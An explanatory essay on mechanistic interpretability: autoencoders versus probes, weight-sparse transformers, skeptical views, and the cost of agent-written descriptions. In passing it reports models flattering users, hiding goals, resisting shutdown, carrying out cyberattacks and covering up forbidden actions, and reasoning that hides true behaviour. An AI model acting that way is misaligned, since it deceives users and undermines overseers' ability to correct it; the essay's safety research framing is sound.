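One likely reason is that an autoencoder loses information. If it fails to reconstruct the part of the activation that holds half the signal separating harmful requests from harmless ones, a feature-based classifier can use only half of that signal, while a probe can use all of it. Classifiers trained on labelled examples also usually beat the neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected as detectors.

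Nanda and his colleagues think their biggest mistake was measuring progress by how accurately autoencoders reconstructed activations. A perfect score would have been wonderful, but nobody knew how much a small improvement in an imperfect score mattered. They say they learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders would do what they had hoped, and much more once they tried to use them for something.

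But learned features did well when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. Researchers used them to find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, and to help discover a model's hidden goal. The team concluded that a researcher with a clear question is better off collecting labelled examples, and that features are best for finding things researchers didn't expect.

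### The ambitious position

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of full understanding in the same month. His first argument compares it to debugging. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values and guessing what went wrong, but each run gives little information and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger shows the program's whole state, and using one often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks that understanding mechanisms would help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a well-behaved model might only be pretending.

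His second argument is that future AI will probably look very different from today's models. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working than someone who found it by trial and error, who will find out only when it fails.

He also argues that progress on ambitious work can be measured. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker tests and tighten them as methods improve.

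#### Training a network to be readable

The progress he has in mind comes mainly from his own team. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

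They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do the task when every other part was held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the mark the model writes.

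Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Again an early layer marks each opening bracket, but the next step is crude. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to mean a list within a list. Say that each opening bracket counts as 1 and the cut-off is 0.15. Then

- a simple list with 10 tokens and one opening bracket averages 0.1, so the model closes one bracket
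- a nested list with 10 tokens and two opening brackets averages 0.2, so it closes two
- a nested list with 40 tokens and two opening brackets averages 0.05, so it closes only one, which is wrong

Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full model made it on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An extra opening bracket in a comment before a simple list also fooled the sparse model, as the circuit implies it should. These results support the ambitious argument, because someone who understood one network could predict how it and other networks would fail.

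Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to compete with the strongest models. Scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable is still unsolved. The team examined only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

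Researchers have tried to get around the cost by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small translators that convert the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. They suggest using these pairs of models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as text in which a model deceives someone.

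Even in these models, a description of one circuit covers only a small part of the network. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Gao says that neurons chosen at random from the whole model are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports more encouraging results from trying to explain single weights. The attempt succeeded for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but was much less successful with Pythia-70m, an ordinary model.

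Critics of the ambitious position doubt that anyone could fully interpret a large model, because no person can hold every detail of it in mind. The goal could instead be to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But being certain of an answer would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changes it. If a well-supported but uncertain answer is good enough, the ambitious programme starts to look like the pragmatic one.

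### Can large networks be explained from the bottom up?

Hendrycks and Hiscott have a more basic objection. They compare AI models to weather systems and brains, which scientists study through large-scale patterns instead of molecules or single nerve cells. They also note that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation someone can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a vastly smaller model could probably do the same job. Any explanation that short must therefore leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

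A catalogue avoids part of this objection because nobody has to remember all of it. At 100 characters per neuron, a catalogue of GPT-2 XL's neurons would take up about 31 megabytes, roughly 1% of the size of the model's weights. But it would leave out unusual cases, since 100 characters can't describe everything that activates a neuron.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that gave disappointing results. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an older language model, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another collection of text. A DeepMind team spent months finding the neurons that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, and those neurons worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to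 steer models. The steering vector from the Sonnet 4.5 audit, which appeared after their essay, is one such method, so its success supports their preference.

Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, answers several such objections in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He argues that biologists still work to understand living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them and can inspect every part. He also rejects the claim that the field has produced nothing useful, arguing that studying how models work has repeatedly led to better ones. For instance, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better alternatives to the transformer.

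The objection Potts finds hardest is that interpretability hasn't made AI safer. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users. People noticed this from its behaviour, worked out the cause informally, and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed its circuits or neurons to do this. Potts concedes that interpretability still has no safety success story. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, while also investing in interpretability for the day when such tests stop working.

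He wrote that in August 2025. The Sonnet 4.5 audit could reasonably count as the story he was missing, and so could Anthropic's use of natural language autoencoders to find out why an early Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian. Neither project relied on a catalogue of components.

### Do proxy tasks crowd out understanding?

In 2026, some people complained that the pragmatic approach combines the drawbacks of both alternatives. Researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model, but other people judge them against methods that don't require it. Suppose a team spends three months learning how a model represents lying and uses this to build a lie detector that is right 88% of the time. If a probe that took an afternoon is right 90% of the time, the three months look wasted, even if the team now knows when both detectors will fail. Over time, these critics argued, the field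 would keep the methods that win such comparisons and lose the ones that explain models.

The DeepMind team notes that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to find a goal secretly trained into a model, or to predict the smallest prompt change that will stop a behaviour. They also warn that people can optimise too hard for a proxy. A lie detector might do well on a test by spotting sentences like "I should lie now", but miss a model that lies more carefully.

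But the best example Nanda, Engels and colleagues give, the evaluation-awareness work by Lindsey's team, partly supports the complaint. They report that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. His team started the work because they were curious what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that people were really using it. A team that insisted on a proxy task from the start might not have tried this.

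Lindsey's own team at Anthropic has since become more pragmatic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but over the past year had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

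The update came only weeks after Cammarata's essay, which, according to thezvi, people outside interpretability greeted far more enthusiastically than specialists did.

Lindsey also gives a reason that counts against the simplest methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to its behaviour than that of an earlier model. DeepMind's researchers explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its reasoning, which would not have worked if the model had not written down its confusion. As models write down less of their reasoning, methods that examine activations become more valuable. This strengthens the case for interpretability in general, but a probe or a text description of a whole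 activation may be enough, and neither requires a catalogue of components.

### What cheap AI agents change

Many of these judgements assume that interpretability takes a lot of skilled people's time. Barez and colleagues note that automated interpretability also assumes human analysis is the bottleneck. AI agents have made descriptions very cheap to write. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimates that describing every learned feature in one public set for GPT-2 would cost about $65 with GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and $1,088 with the larger GPT-4o.

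A description is useful only if it is right, and checking one costs more than writing it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) compared writing a description in one attempt with using an agent that invents test cases, measures the feature's activations on them, and revises its description four times. The agent method used 13 language model calls per feature and cost 34 times as much as the single attempt. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), one model writes a description and a cheaper one grades it. Writing takes about 4,200 tokens and grading about 26,650, so grading accounts for more than half the cost even at the cheaper model's prices.

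| What the money pays for | Cost per component |
|---|---|
| One description in a single attempt, with a small model | about 0.02 cents |
| A description tested and revised four times, with a small model | 0.6 cents |
| The same, with a leading model | up to 13 cents |
| A description and a separate grade | 2.35 cents |
| Three people checking one description on 180 inputs | about $2.20 |

At 2.35 cents each, describing and grading all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would cost about $7,200. The same work would take one person 25 years. At 13 cents per description, testing and revising a description for both poles of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B with a leading model would cost at most about $119,000. These figures are rough because both studies priced learned features instead of neurons, and the 13 cents is projected from a test on 26 features. Both sums are small for a large AI company, so Premise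 4 is much harder to defend on grounds of cost than it was when a catalogue would have taken up someone's career.

Having people check every GPT-2 XL description would cost about $676,000, and they would still make mistakes. A language model doing the checking may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the description. Testing a description against the network's real activations, as the agent did, is safer because the activations can show that the description is wrong, but only on the test cases the agent tries.

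Agents are also taking over work beyond describing single components. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system in which separate agents propose a hypothesis, run experiments with a library of 32 interpretability methods, verify the results and decide what to try next. A person only has to supply the topic. Explaining how components work together is harder to automate. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), programs can increasingly find the parts of a circuit, but people still do most of the explaining.

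It is also hard to tell how good the agents are at this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with those published by human researchers, and found problems with judging the agent by whether they agreed. For example, an agent might agree with a published explanation because it saw the paper in training, or disagree because the explanation is wrong. The study proposes a check based on whether components can replace one another in the network, which needs no expert opinion.

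### When each approach makes sense

General analysis methods are the best choice for someone who has a specific question, a prompt that shows the behaviour and a way to test the answer. The pragmatic researchers' reasons apply fully in this case, and their examples show that a day with simple methods can settle a question that sounds deep. Gao's reasons count against this only if the simple methods don't rule out either of two explanations that would call for different remedies.

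In that case, it makes sense to study selected components, as Anthropic did with the 23 models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous knowledge. Researchers who aim to interpret every component also mostly study selected ones in practice. Gao's team chose simple tasks and explained about a dozen parts for the simplest. The knowledge that carried over to other models was about how networks count brackets, which researchers could have learned without cataloguing every component.

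Interpreting only selected components can also save money. In Llama 3.2 1B, an average prompt activates features about 4,200 times, so describing and grading all of them could cost up to $98 for a single prompt. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* limits the work to the 100 most important, which costs at most $2.35.

Saving effort is hardly enough to justify describing every component. A team that writes and keeps a description the first time anyone asks about a component will never write more descriptions than a complete catalogue needs, and will usually write far fewer. Collecting examples is different, because running a model on 10 billion tokens takes about the same amount of computation whether a program records one neuron or all of them. It therefore makes sense to record them all and write the descriptions later.

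The best reason to write every description in advance is to search them for things nobody has thought to ask about. DeepMind's researchers found learned features most useful for this, which supports describing every component when an auditor has no particular suspicion to test. Cammarata's argument that each explanation makes the next one easier would be another reason if experiments showed that the benefit extends beyond a component's close neighbours. In either case, machines would have to check the descriptions well enough for people to trust them. Developers would also have to repeat the work whenever they trained a new model from scratch.
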